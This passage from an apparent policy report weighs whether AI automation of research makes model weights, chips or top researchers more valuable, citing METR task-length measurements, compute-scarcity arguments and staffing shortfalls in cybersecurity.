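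*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with what OpenAI and Google found in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. This is a good reason not to treat a long benchmark task as equal to a long piece of real research. It doesn't contradict the doubling at Anthropic, where people still direct the work, because a company can progress twice as fast even with AI that needs constant supervision.

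Chips may turn out to be scarcer than either researchers or copied models. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest versions of the claim that extra research labour is useless without extra computing power. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, especially if some methods work only in very large training runs. In that case, stolen models that can do AI research would be worth less than they seem, and protecting data centres would matter more.

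Better protection also takes people. Lohn says the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, is short of staff after layoffs. AI now finds software flaws faster than people can deal with them, and some maintainers have closed the programmes that rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws. The labs' own security teams probably include many foreign specialists, so excluding them could make a lab's models easier to steal.

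Evidence as of November 2026 suggests that automation has made weights and chips more valuable but has not made the best researchers less valuable. It has probably made it less harmful to lose people who mainly write and optimise code, which is the work models do best. If models start to produce evaluations that METR's staff want to use, or papers that expert reviewers accept, the case for accepting departures to protect weights will become much stronger.
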